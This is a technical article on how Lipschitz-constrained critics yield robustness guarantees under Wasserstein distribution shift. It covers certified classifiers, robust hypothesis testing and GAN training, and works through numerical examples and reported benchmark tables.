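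A critic centred between the two means has a mean of LW/2 on the real data and −LW/2 on the generated samples. A shift of r changes either mean by at most rL, so both means keep their signs as long as r is below W/2, which is half the radius in the corollary. For the point masses, this limit is 1.5. Moving the threshold increases the tolerance on one side but reduces it on the other. For example, x − 0.5 tolerates a shift of up to 2.5 in the real data but only 0.5 in the generated samples. No function, Lipschitz or not, can tolerate a shift of W/2 on both sides, because an equal mixture of P+ and P− is within W/2 of each, and its mean score can't be both positive and negative.

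The corollary still implies that the Lipschitz bound is exact for a Kantorovich potential at every radius r up to W, even if the potential is neither convex nor concave. Mixing a share r/W of generated samples into the real data shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of r and lowers the potential's mean by exactly r. A trained critic usually falls short of this ideal. If it has L = 1 but separates the means by only 80% of W, the same mixture lowers its mean by 0.8r, so the worst-case drop is between 0.8r and r.

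In practice, a hard limit on the slope or a penalty on its square stops the critic from growing indefinitely. With a penalty of cL², the best critic is a potential multiplied by W/(2c), so c changes the scale of the scores but not their sign. The critic 0.1(x − 1.5) has a tenth of the slope and a tenth of the mean score of x − 1.5, but both tolerate the same shift of 1.5, so a small Lipschitz constant is informative only relative to the size of the scores.

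### From mean scores to errors

Husain also suggests certifying a binary classifier by checking that its mean score on a reference distribution, minus εL, is at least 0. This certifies only the average score, so a filter that accepts positive scores can still fail. For example, if all the data is at 3, the critic x − 1.5 passes the check at ε = 1.4, but an adversary can move 93% of the data to 1.5, where the score is 0 and the filter rejects it.

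A bound on the error rate needs information about individual scores. Pick a margin γ > 0. A sample that starts with a score of at least γ must travel at least γ/L before its score can reach 0. If the average distance travelled is at most ε, then at most a share Lε/γ of the mass can travel that far. Any other sample that ends with a score of 0 or less must have started below γ. So for every Q in the ball,

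share of Q with score ≤ 0 ≤ share of P with score < γ + Lε/γ

The bound holds for every γ, so we can choose the γ that makes it smallest. With the data at 3, ε = 0.3 and γ = 1.5, the bound on the error rate is 20%, which the adversary reaches by moving a fifth of the data to 1.5. Now suppose a critic with L = 1 gives 5% of the real samples a score below 0.5 and 20% of them a score below 1. If ε = 0.05, then γ = 0.5 gives a bound of 5% + 10% = 15%, and γ = 1 gives 20% + 5% = 25%. The critic is therefore guaranteed to reject at most 15% of the shifted data.

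A critic resists errors if few of its scores are low relative to its slope. Training with the Wasserstein objective instead maximizes the difference between the critic's mean scores on two distributions.

### Why a pure Wasserstein critic can classify badly

Suppose half the real data sits at 1 and half at 11, while half the generated samples sit at 0 and half at 10. Each real point is matched with a generated point at a distance of 1, so W = 1. The critic x − 5.5, which is centred between the two means, attains this value. Yet it misclassifies half of all samples, because it scores the real samples at 1 as −4.5 and the generated samples at 10 as 4.5. A function that equals 0.5 at the real points and −0.5 at the generated ones, with slopes no steeper than 1 in between, attains the same value and makes no errors.

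The two potentials achieve the same objective value, but a slight change in the data makes the bad one better. If 51% of the real data sits at 11 and 49% at 1, then 1% of the mass must cross the gap between 1 and 10. Every optimal potential must then have slope 1 from 0 to 11, so no threshold on its score separates the classes.

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization*, found this failure on "two moons", a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. They trained a network on the Wasserstein objective and centred its output between the two class means. The crescents are easy to separate, but the two classes' scores overlapped, and the boundary was poor, though better than chance.

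Their remedy adds a hinge loss. With y = 1 for one class and y = −1 for the other, a 1-Lipschitz network minimises

E_P−[h] − E_P+[h] + λ·E[max(0, 1 − y·h(x))]

The hinge term penalizes every sample whose score is on the wrong side of the threshold or less than 1 from it. In the four-point example, its average is 2.75 for x − 5.5 and 0.5 for the alternating function, so even a small λ is enough to favor the alternating function. A hinge loss alone is zero for samples that clear the margin, but the Wasserstein term keeps pushing their scores apart, which increases their distance from the boundary.

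Serrurier and colleagues prove that the combined objective is still the dual of a transport problem, but one in which a sample's weight may grow by a factor of up to 1 + λ. The plan can therefore put more weight on the closest pairs, which are the hardest to classify. They also prove that if the two classes are equally common and always more than 2δ apart, the best function with slope at most 1/δ makes no errors.

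They tested the method on the ten-class datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and on detecting eyeglasses in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. For the ten-class problems they used one critic per class, trained to separate that class from the rest. They compared the method with alternatives including adversarial training, which trains on perturbed inputs, and Lipschitz-constrained networks with other losses. All methods used the same architecture except for their activation functions and weight normalisation. Networks trained with the combined loss were the most robust on all three datasets under the DeepFool attack, measured on 2,000 test images. The table gives percentage accuracy on CelebA under three further attacks, with attack size measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

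| Attack and size | Adversarial training | Constrained, hinge loss | Constrained, log loss | Constrained, hinge plus Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 97.2 | 94.5 | 96.1 |
| FGSM, 5 | 83.0 | 37.7 | 43.9 | 64.0 |
| PGD, 2 | 82.0 | 88.7 | 84.2 | 88.8 |
| PGD, 5 | 61.4 | 34.9 | 48.0 | 69.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 2 | 32.1 | 80.8 | 79.0 | 88.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 5 | 13.2 | 29.5 | 32.8 | 56.4 |

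Adversarial training does best only against FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. Against the two iterative attacks, the combined loss does best at both sizes, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about two points. Because 62% of the test portraits show no glasses, a classifier that always predicted "no glasses" would score 62% under any attack, more than the 56.4% at size 5 in the last row.

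These are also results from 2021 against particular attacks, so they only show that those attacks failed. The method also provides certificates, but they are approximate for convolutional networks because the constant that Serrurier and colleagues used to normalise convolutional layers isn't a strict upper bound, as they acknowledge.

### Certificates for single inputs

The Lipschitz bound also applies to individual inputs. If h(x) is positive, the score stays positive at every input less than h(x)/L away from x. For the critic x − 1.5 and the input 3, this distance is 1.5.

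With several classes, the margin is the highest score minus the runner-up. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a known Lipschitz constant, gives the certificate for Euclidean distances as the margin divided by L√2, where L is the constant of the whole vector of scores. The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the top score falls while the runner-up rises by the same amount. If the network instead limits the slope of each class's score separately to L, as Serrurier and colleagues do with L = 1, the divisor is 2L.

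A large margin does not guarantee robustness if the Lipschitz constant L is unknown. Brau and colleagues show this with two networks and the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24. They also stress that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so a confidently wrong prediction can be certified too.

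Certified accuracy at radius r is the fraction of test samples that the network classifies correctly and certifies to at least r. *LiST* (2026) explains that certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true accuracy under the worst perturbation of that size, while accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled 1-Lipschitz image classifiers to billions of parameters. The table shows their certified accuracy in per cent, which is among the best reported recently. The radii are Euclidean distances with pixel values between 0 and 1, so a radius of 36/255 equals a change of 36 brightness levels in one colour channel of a single pixel.

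| Dataset and network size | No perturbation | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 million parameters | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million, extra synthetic images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 512 million, extra synthetic images | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

On the full ImageNet dataset, a two-billion-parameter network reaches 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Training for the larger radius of 1 lowers accuracy by 16 points, to 41.0%, and gives 22.4% certified accuracy.

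Adding noise inside the network can extend the certified radius. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) combines Lipschitz-limited layers with random noise and reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 44.3% at radius 0.75 and 85.4% at radius 0. Randomised smoothing, an older method that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, reaches 26.1% and 75.3% respectively at the same noise level. The new guarantee applies to the network's average output over the noise, not to the output of a single run.

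Certified accuracy also gives a bound for a Wasserstein ball, by the same argument as the margin bound. P is the test set here, and the adversary can't change labels. An adversary must move a certified sample further than r to change its prediction, so the error rate under Q is at most the share of samples not certified at radius r, plus ε/r. The larger CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 7.3% of unaltered images. With the best of the three radii, its error rate is at most 18.3% + 7.1% = 25.4% for ε = 0.01, and 31.4% + 17.7% = 49.1% for ε = 0.05. Using all three radii together, and letting the adversary attack the least protected samples first, lowers the second bound to 42.6%. Against the pointwise adversary, who can move each image by at most 0.05, the error rate is at most 18.3%.

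All of this assumes that the software computes L correctly. Brau and colleagues describe a formal verification project that found exploitable flaws in the reference code of GloRo, a method for training certified networks. In one demonstration, the flawed code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. The power method, a common way to compute a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

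The networks in these tests are classifiers trained to produce large margins. The same calculation works for a GAN critic, but GAN training usually has no term that keeps individual scores away from a threshold. The certified radius may therefore be close to zero for many inputs.

### Tests designed for two Wasserstein balls

One can also fix the two Wasserstein balls in advance and look for the best decision rule, instead of training a critic and then checking how much shift it tolerates. Xie, Gao and Xie (2021) do this for two small sets of samples in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*. Their rule π assigns each input x a probability π(x) of deciding that it came from the first distribution. They minimise the worst-case sum of the two error rates when an adversary may pick any distribution from each ball.

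If both distributions were known, the lowest possible sum would be 1 minus their total variation distance (on a 0-to-1 scale). The adversary therefore picks the pair closest in total variation, called the least favourable distributions. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) likewise describes robust testing as a search for the pair hardest to distinguish. Xie and colleagues prove that the minimum and maximum can be swapped, so solving for this pair also yields the optimal rule.

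Computing the pair reduces to a finite problem, even though the search is over infinitely many distributions. To make the two distributions overlap, the adversary has to move mass from both sides to a common point. The point that minimizes the total distance moved can always be one of the training samples. The only unknowns are then the amounts of mass to move between each pair of samples, which a convex program can find. Once the pairwise distances are known, the size of the program depends on the number of samples and not on the dimension of the data.

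In their toy example, the first distribution has one sample at −2, the second has samples at 1 and 3, and both radii are 1. The least favourable distributions put the following masses on the three points.

| Point | First distribution | Second distribution | Optimal π |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0 |

Summing the smaller mass in each row gives 0.60, the lowest worst-case sum of errors that any rule can achieve. The optimal π lies on a straight line with slope −1/5. Its errors on the unshifted samples add up to 0.2, and 2εL adds 0.4, for a total of 0.6. So the optimal rule here is itself a critic with outputs limited to between 0 and 1, and the inequality that opened this section holds with equality for it. The limited range also removes the difficulty with Husain's corollary, because a critic can no longer lower its loss indefinitely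 by getting steeper.

The same approach improves on the thresholded critic for the point masses at 0 and 3. With ε = 0.3, a threshold at 1.5 allows an error rate of 20% on each side. A rule that accepts x as real with probability x/3, clipped to [0, 1], has slope 1/3, so each error rate is at most 10%. This rule has no sharp boundary, so the adversary no longer gains by moving samples just far enough to reach one. The sum of the two errors grows as 2ε/3 and reaches 1 at the half-distance limit, ε = 1.5, where the rule is no better than a coin toss.

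Xie and colleagues tested their method with very little training data. In the simulated experiment, each class was a mixture of two Gaussians in 100 dimensions, with 10 training samples per class and 1,000 test samples. In the MNIST experiment, they trained on five images per class. They chose the radii by cross-validation and averaged the error rates over 500 trials. When classifying several samples from the same class together, they used a majority vote.

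| Method | Simulated, 1 sample | Simulated, 10 samples | MNIST, 1 image | MNIST, 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein test | 21.5% | 5.8% | 35.7% | 9.6% |
| Fitted Gaussian mixture | 25.9% | 8.5% | – | – |
| Support vector machine | 35.6% | 26.4% | 36.7% | 10.1% |
| Three-layer neural network | 41.6% | 32.7% | – | – |
| Logistic regression | 49.3% | 48.7% | 37.3% | 10.6% |

The advantage is large on the simulated data and about one percentage point on MNIST. In both experiments, the test samples came from the same distribution as the training samples. The results show that the method works well with scarce data, where the main shift is the gap between a few training samples and the distribution they came from. They don't measure how well it works under a changed scanner or a deliberate attack.

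The theory for choosing the radius has the same focus. Xie and colleagues show that, for n samples in d dimensions, a radius of order n^(−1/d) is enough for the balls to contain a pair of distributions whose optimal test is also optimal for the true pair. In 100 dimensions, halving a radius of that order would take 2^100 times as many samples. They present this rate as a worst case that further assumptions about the data may improve.

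Large datasets are also a problem. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the number of unknowns in the program grows with the square of the number of samples, which makes it impractical with thousands of samples. They also object that the resulting rule is defined only at the training points and loses its optimality when smoothed to cover new inputs. The objection about optimality is too strong, because Xie and colleagues derive a range of values that π can take at each new input without losing optimality, and they clip the smoothed rule to that range.

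Xu and colleagues instead train a neural network to move samples towards a worst-case distribution. The computation grows only linearly with the number of samples, and the trained network can also move samples outside its training data. Their ball uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, which averages squared distances and so penalizes moving a few samples very far more heavily. Training uses gradient descent and may miss the worst case, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss for the rule under attack.

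## What does a constrained critic guarantee about the generator?

A GAN's objective measures the mismatch between the generator's output and the data. If every allowed critic has a slope of at most L, shifting the data by a Wasserstein distance of ε raises that mismatch by at most εL. This is the third theorem in Husain's paper. It holds for any generator, good or bad, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another.

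### The theorem and its proof

The general statement covers any IPM d_F, any set of critics H and any f-GAN objective:

sup over Q with d_F(Q, P) ≤ ε of GAN_{f,H}(µ; Q) ≤ GAN_{f,H}(µ; P) + ε · sup over h in H of Θ(h)

For a Wasserstein ball, Θ(h) is the Lipschitz constant of h, so the last term is εL, where L is the largest Lipschitz constant that H allows.

To prove the Wasserstein case, take any critic h in H. The Lipschitz bound gives E_Q[h] ≤ E_P[h] + εL. The other half of the objective, E_µ[f*(h)], doesn't involve the data, so we can subtract it from both sides:

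E_Q[h] − E_µ[f*(h)] ≤ E_P[h] − E_µ[f*(h)] + εL ≤ GAN_{f,H}(µ; P) + εL

The right-hand side is the same for every h, so it also bounds the largest value of the left-hand side, which is GAN_{f,H}(µ; Q). Swapping P and Q shows that the objective can't fall by more than εL either.

Husain's own proof uses the exact penalty Λ(h) and contains an equality just before the final bound:

sup over Q in the ball of GAN_{f,H}(µ; Q) = sup over h in H of { E_P[h] + Λ(h) − E_µ[f*(h)] }

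The penalty has a plus sign here because a steep critic gives the adversary more to exploit. GANs that penalise the critic subtract the penalty, so they don't optimise this worst case.

The bound εL is exact for the Wasserstein and KL objectives if the space is unbounded, P and µ both lie in a bounded region, and H contains every function with slope at most L. A critic can follow a near-optimal h inside the region and rise with slope L far outside it, where neither distribution has mass. The adversary then moves a tiny fraction of the data to where the critic is high. On a bounded domain, the bound can be loose. For example, if inputs must lie between 0 and 3, with the data at 3 and the generator's output at 0, no shift of the data can increase the distance between them.

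### The triangle inequality

For a Wasserstein GAN with L = 1, the objective is W1(P, µ), and the theorem becomes

W1(Q, µ) ≤ W1(P, µ) + ε

By the triangle inequality, moving the data changes a generator's Wasserstein distance from them by at most the distance they move. If the data are at 3, a generator that outputs 0 is at distance 3, one that outputs 2.9 is at distance 0.1, and a perfect generator is at distance 0. If the data then move to 3.3, these distances become 3.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so each grows by 0.3.

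Because the added term doesn't depend on µ, the generator that minimises the ordinary objective also minimises the bound, so ordinary training needs no modification. Husain observes that ε and F interact only with the critics and not with µ, and concludes that choosing a regularised set of critics is important.

But the same observation limits what the theorem can say about a generator. The Lipschitz constraint makes the measure of mismatch robust, whichever generator we measure. The bound applies even to a generator trained without a critic, as long as we measure its distance from the data with 1-Lipschitz critics afterwards. For example, a lookup table that returns random training images has a distance of 0 from the training set, so it gets the best possible bound, ε.

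The generator that minimises the bound may not minimise the exact worst-case distance. Suppose that 0 and 3 are the only possible values, all the data are at 3 and ε = 0.3, so the adversary can move up to a tenth of the data to 0. A generator that copies the data has a worst-case distance of 0.3, while one that outputs 0 in 5% of cases has a worst-case distance of 0.15. But the bound is 0.3 for the first generator and 0.45 for the second. Minimising the bound therefore makes the generator copy the training data, even though its worst-case distance would be smaller if it sometimes output 0.

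### The size of L in f-GANs

In a Wasserstein GAN, raising L from 1 to 10 multiplies both the objective and the added term by ten, so only the units change. In other f-GANs, f* is curved, so L changes more than the units. Suppose that the data are at 3 and the generator outputs 0 and 3 equally often. Then W1 is 1.5, and the KL divergence of the data from the generator's distribution is log 2, or 0.693. With slope at most L, the KL objective is log(2 / (1 + e^(−3L))). The table shows the results for ε = 0.3. Moving all the data to 3.3 attains the bound in every row.

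| L | L × W1 | KL objective | Added term εL | KL objective with data at 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.139 | 0.03 | 0.169 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.645 | 0.3 | 0.945 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.693 | 3 | 3.693 |

With the data at 3, the objective is below both the KL divergence and L × W1 in every row. *(f,Γ)-Divergences* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2020) studies such objectives in general, with Γ as the class of critics. Its definition also optimises over a constant added to the critic, but this changes nothing for Lipschitz critics, because a constant doesn't affect the slope. The objective can't exceed the f-divergence, because restricting the critics can only lower the supremum. It also can't exceed the IPM, the largest value of E_P[h] − E_µ[h] over critics in Γ, because f(1) = 0 implies f*(t) ≥ t.

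Birrell and colleagues also show that the objective is the cost of turning the generator's distribution into the data in two stages. For critics with slope at most L, it is

inf over η of { D_f(η‖µ) + L · W1(P, η) }

A plan first redistributes the generator's mass among the points where it already sits, which gives η, and then transports η to the data. In the example with L = 1, the optimal plan raises the share of mass at 3 from 50% to 95.3%, which contributes 0.502, and moves the remaining 4.7% from 0 to 3, which contributes 0.142. The total is 0.645 (0.6446 before rounding). The formula also shows that Husain's theorem is a triangle inequality for f-GANs, as it is for other GANs, because shifting the data by ε affects only the transport term and changes it by at most εL.

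When L is small, the optimal plan is almost pure transport, and the objective is close to L × W1. In the table, the two differ by about 7% at L = 0.1. *How does Lipschitz Regularization Influence GAN Training?* (Qin, Mitra and Wonka, 2018) argues that this is the main reason Lipschitz regularisation helps. It confines a loss function to a range where it is almost linear, so different losses "effectively work in the same way". The paper reports, with supporting experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, that losses perform poorly when regularisation doesn't make them nearly linear. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) likewise finds that the original GAN loss can give the generator uninformative gradients, but behaves well with a quadratic penalty on the critic's Lipschitz constant.

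A nearly linear loss has a drawback on heavy-tailed data, where extreme values are common. Birrell and colleagues trained GANs on such data lying on a low-dimensional surface. An ordinary f-GAN and a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty both did very badly or failed to converge, while a GAN that combined a suitable f with a Lipschitz constraint learned the distribution. On CIFAR-10, their method also produced better images than Wasserstein GANs and kept working at learning rates that made a Wasserstein GAN collapse. They conjecture that the curvature of the objective explains this stability.

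### Discrimination against robustness

Increasing L from 1 to 10 in the table raises the objective by 0.05 and raises the added term by 2.7. The steeper critics are slightly better at distinguishing this generator from the data, but the objective becomes much more sensitive to shifts.

Husain describes this trade-off by using the critic set H itself to define the ball (F = H). No critic then has a complexity above 1, and the added term is ε, but the ball depends on H. If H contains all critics with slope at most L, the IPM is L × W1, so a ball of radius ε is a Wasserstein ball of radius ε/L. With ε = 0.3, the guarantee covers Wasserstein shifts of up to 0.3 for L = 1 and up to 0.03 for L = 10.

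If H contains only constants, the ball contains every distribution, but the objective is zero for every generator, so the guarantee is worthless. Less extreme choices of H can have a similar problem. If the critics can measure only the average brightness of an image, the ball includes any collection of images with the right average brightness, even pure noise. The theorem correctly guarantees that the objective will barely change, because the objective depends only on brightness.

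Pinto and Birmpa studied how the best critic for the KL objective changes as L grows. The answer depends on how much the data and the generator's output overlap:

- If the ratio of their densities stays between two positive constants, the best critics approach the ordinary KL critic, 1 + log(P/µ), at least along a subsequence of values of L.
- If both distributions are finite sets of points and the generator produces every data point, the scores of the data points stay bounded. The scores of any other generated points fall towards −∞.
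- If the two finite sets have no points in common, the scores of the data points rise towards +∞, while those of the generated points stay bounded above.

In one of their examples, the generator produces the six points −2, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 equally often, and the data are the first four. The KL divergence is log 1.5, or 0.4055. The constrained objective is 0.3697 at L = 1 and matches the KL divergence to four decimal places at L = 5. Going from L = 1 to L = 5 therefore raises the objective by 0.036, while with ε = 0.1 it raises the added term by 0.4, eleven times as much.

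When the data and generated samples are finite sets with no points in common, as is usual with images, the objective keeps growing with L, and the two-stage formula gives the rate. Let m be the average distance from a data point to the nearest of k equally weighted generated samples. The transport term is at least Lm, because η can only put mass on generated samples. Sending each data point to its nearest sample achieves Lm, and the redistribution this requires adds at most log k. The objective therefore lies between Lm and Lm + log k.

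For large L, the objective and the added term both grow in proportion to L, so a shift can raise the objective by a fraction of about ε/m. In a Wasserstein GAN the fraction is ε/W1, which is never larger because W1 is at least m. The steep KL critics are mostly insensitive to how often the generator produces each sample, so a given shift can raise their objective by a larger fraction.

Pinto and Birmpa suggest starting with a small L, when the generator is far from the data, and raising L during training. They leave open whether this improves convergence or sample quality. Husain's theorem implies that the objective would be most sensitive to shifts at the end of such a schedule.

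### Classifiers trained on generated samples

Several groups had used GANs to make classifiers more robust, by training a classifier on the generator's samples. Husain also concludes that if the GAN's critics are regularised, the classifier "will consequently be robust", but he gives no proof or experiment for this step. One NeurIPS reviewer asked for more discussion and, if possible, empirical evidence, and found it unclear how relevant the robustness view of GANs was to practitioners. The meta-reviewer called the GAN results "more tentative" than those on DRO.

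We can derive what the claim needs. Let ℓ be the classifier's loss on an example, and K the Lipschitz constant of ℓ. For any Q in the ball around P,

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_µ[ℓ] + K · W1(Q, µ) ≤ E_µ[ℓ] + K · (W1(P, µ) + ε)

The first step applies the Lipschitz bound to a shift from µ to Q, and the second uses the triangle inequality. The GAN's critic can help make W1(P, µ) small, but constraining it does not limit K, which is a property of the classifier and its loss.

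Even a perfect generator doesn't guarantee that a classifier trained on its samples is robust. Suppose that half the data are at 0 with label A and half are at 3 with label B, and that a generator trained against a 1-Lipschitz critic reproduces them exactly. Two classifiers trained on its samples, one with its threshold at 2.99 and the other at 1.5, both make no errors on those samples. An adversary that can shift the data by an average of 0.01 can move every B from 3 to 2.98, and the first classifier then gets all of them wrong, an error rate of 50%. With the same budget, the adversary can move only 0.67% of the data to the second classifier's threshold.

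Training the classifier directly on the data gives the bound E_P[ℓ] + Kε, without the term K · W1(P, µ). Using a generator therefore improves the guarantee only if it lowers the loss or K by enough to offset that term. Extra samples might do that. Hu and colleagues, for example, trained their larger CIFAR-10 classifier on additional synthetic images, but its certificates come from its own 1-Lipschitz layers.

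If the adversary can't change labels, W1(P, µ) is infinite unless the generator produces each class exactly as often as it occurs in the data. A generator that makes 51% cats when the data contain 50% would get no guarantee from this bound. Assigning a finite transport cost to label changes avoids the problem, but K must then also account for how much the loss changes when a label flips.

For an f-GAN, we also have to convert the objective into a Wasserstein distance. Suppose that the KL objective has value δ and the domain has diameter D. In the two-stage formula, redistribution costs at most δ, so by Pinsker's inequality (which bounds total variation by KL) it moves at most √(δ/2) of the mass, over a distance of at most D. Transport also costs at most δ, so it covers an average distance of at most δ/L. Together,

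W1(P, µ) ≤ D√(δ/2) + δ/L

Here δ must be the supremum over all critics with slope at most L. A trained network gives only a lower bound on this supremum, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee that W1(P, µ) is small.

### Training against a worst-case adversary

Another approach is to search for harmful shifts during training. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Generative Adversarial Network*, define small Wasserstein balls around the distributions of the generator's input noise, the real data and the generated samples. The generator trains on the noise that makes its output least convincing. The critic trains on real and generated samples altered to make them harder to tell apart. Unlike the term εL, these perturbations depend on the current generator, so they can change which generator training produces.

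The practical algorithm is simpler than the theory. Zhang and colleagues measure transport by squared distance and replace the limit on it with a penalty per unit. The algorithm then searches for the worst direction to move each sample and moves every sample the same distance, 0.01 for the noise and 4 for the images. This is closer to the pointwise adversary than to one that can use all the allowed transport on a few samples. The training loss weights the perturbed samples a tenth as much as the ordinary ones.

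They added this procedure to several existing GANs. The table shows the Inception score on CIFAR-10, which uses an image classifier to measure how recognisable and varied the generated images are. Higher scores are better. DCGAN is a convolutional GAN with the original loss, and Banach WGAN extends the Wasserstein GAN to other measures of distance between images.

| Perturbations during training | WGAN with gradient penalty | Same, residual network | DCGAN | Banach WGAN |
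|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.77 | 7.76 | 5.70 | 8.08 |
| Random | 5.82 | 7.75 | 5.76 | 8.03 |
| Worst-case, generator only | 5.89 | 7.86 | 5.80 | 8.11 |
| Worst-case, critic only | 5.87 | 8.01 | 6.02 | 8.23 |
| Worst-case, both | 5.91 | 8.25 | 6.11 | 8.40 |

Random perturbations of the same size have little effect, so the gains come from choosing the direction. Most of the improvement comes from the critic's side, except in the first column, where all the differences are small. For the residual network, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images' features in an image classifier, also fell from 22.19 to 19.79 (lower is better). Three of the four baselines already limited the critic's slope in some way, so the worst-case search added a benefit beyond that of the constraint alone.

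These scores measure image quality on ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues ran one test of robustness, feeding the generators worst-case noise and producing 50,000 images from each, five times over. The Inception scores of the ordinary GANs fell, while those of the robust versions stayed about the same. In this test the adversary controls the generator's input, whereas in Husain's theorem the adversary changes the data. Zhang and colleagues also prove that robust training gives a smaller upper bound on the gap between performance on the training samples and on the full distribution, but this doesn't guarantee that the gap itself is smaller.

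### One objective with and without the constraint

Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination*, trained GANs on the same objective with and without a limit on the critic's slope. Their critic h returns a number between 0 and 1. When real and generated samples are equally common, the objective is half the difference between the critic's mean outputs on the two, (E_P[h] − E_µ[h])/2. Without the slope limit, its supremum is half the total variation distance (on a 0-to-1 scale). In the constrained version, which they call BOLT-GAN, h must also be 1-Lipschitz, and the supremum is at most half the W1 distance.

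The constraint makes the objective much more robust. Suppose the generator and the data are both at 3, so the objective is 0. If the data move to 3.001, the unconstrained objective jumps to its maximum of 0.5, while the constrained objective rises to only 0.0005. The constrained objective changes continuously as the data move, which also helps training.

The experiments used a gradient penalty in place of the Lipschitz constraint, applied to the critic's raw score before it is mapped to the range from 0 to 1. The table gives the FID after 20 epochs (passes through the training data). LSUN is a dataset of scene photographs. The last column gives results for a Wasserstein GAN with the same architecture, optimiser and gradient penalty.

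| Dataset | No penalty | BOLT-GAN | Wasserstein GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Over 300 | 44.2 | 60.0 |
| CelebA, 64 × 64 pixels | Over 300 | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| LSUN bedrooms, 64 × 64 pixels | Over 400 | 28.4 | 102.5 |

Without the penalty, training failed on all three datasets. BOLT-GAN also beat the Wasserstein GAN on every dataset. On LSUN bedrooms, the gain was in variety as well as realism, with recall, which estimates how much of the real images' variety the generator covers, rising from 0.098 to 0.450.

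Most of these figures come from single runs, and 20 epochs is a short training time. But BOLT-GAN kept its advantage on CIFAR-10 after 100 epochs, with an FID of 34.9 against the Wasserstein GAN's 68.5. A GAN with a hinge loss and a different method of limiting the slope did almost as well as BOLT-GAN, reaching 35.8. The gap between BOLT-GAN and the Wasserstein GAN is some evidence against the view of Qin and colleagues that all losses work in the same way under Lipschitz regularisation. Squeezing the score complicates the comparison, because it shrinks the gradient that reaches the generator and so changes the relative strength of the penalty. But when Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues varied the penalty's weight from 1 to 20 on CIFAR-10, BOLT-GAN's worst FID at 20 epochs, 46.7, was still well below the Wasserstein GAN's best, 59.6.

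None of these experiments shifted the data. FID compares generated images with real images from the original dataset, so a low value means the generator matches P. With 1-Lipschitz critics, a shift of ε can raise the objective by at most ε/2 for both the CelebA generator with an FID of 9.2 and the failed one with an FID over 300.

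## Does a constrained critic protect learning from corrupted data?

If an adversary has altered the training data, the generator should still match the clean distribution. Limiting the critic's slope helps when the adversary can move the data only a short distance on average, though simpler methods often do just as well. It doesn't help much against outliers, a small share of samples that the adversary can place anywhere. For those, the critic's output range must also be limited.

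### Wasserstein contamination

*Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination* (Liu and Loh, 2021) studies corruption that moves the data a small distance on average. The training samples come from some Q with W1(Q, P) ≤ ε, where P is the clean distribution. P belongs to a known family, such as Gaussians with an unknown mean, and the goal is to estimate its unknown parameters. The generator can therefore be very simple. To estimate a mean, it adds a vector θ to standard Gaussian noise, and training adjusts θ until the critic can't separate the output from the training samples.

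Ideally, the generator would minimise W1(P, µ), but P is unobserved. By the triangle inequality, W1(P, µ) is at most W1(Q, µ) + ε, so ordinary Wasserstein training on the corrupted data minimises an upper bound on W1(P, µ). If the generator can produce P, its best fit to Q is at most ε away from Q, and so at most 2ε from P.

The second step deals with sampling error. The W1 distance between n samples and the distribution they came from typically shrinks only as n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. With 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions, n^(−1/d) is 0.91. Liu and Loh avoid this slow rate by restricting the critic to a small class of Lipschitz networks. The first layer of each network applies the logistic function to weighted sums of the inputs, with weight vectors of length at most B. Every later layer combines the previous outputs with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Such a critic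 has a Lipschitz constant of at most B/4, and its scores for any two inputs differ by at most 2. For all critics in the class at once, the mean score on the samples differs from the true mean by an error of order √(d/n), and √(d/n) is 0.1 in the same example.

### The error bound

Let H be this class of critics, k the number of layers and µ̂ the output of the trained generator. Liu and Loh prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

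sup over h in H of |E_P[h] − E_µ̂[h]| ≤ 2C·2^k·√(d/n) + 2C·√(2 log(1/δ)/n) + Bε/2

where C is a universal constant. The first term is the sampling error, which doubles with each layer, so the bound favours shallow critics. The second allows for an unlucky sample. The third equals 2εL for L = B/4. One εL comes from replacing P by Q. The other arises because a generator that produced P exactly would still mismatch the corrupted data by up to εL, and the trained generator only has to do as well as that one.

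The bound has no term for imperfect training. Liu and Loh assume that training finds the best generator and the best critic, and they acknowledge that nothing guarantees this for neural networks.

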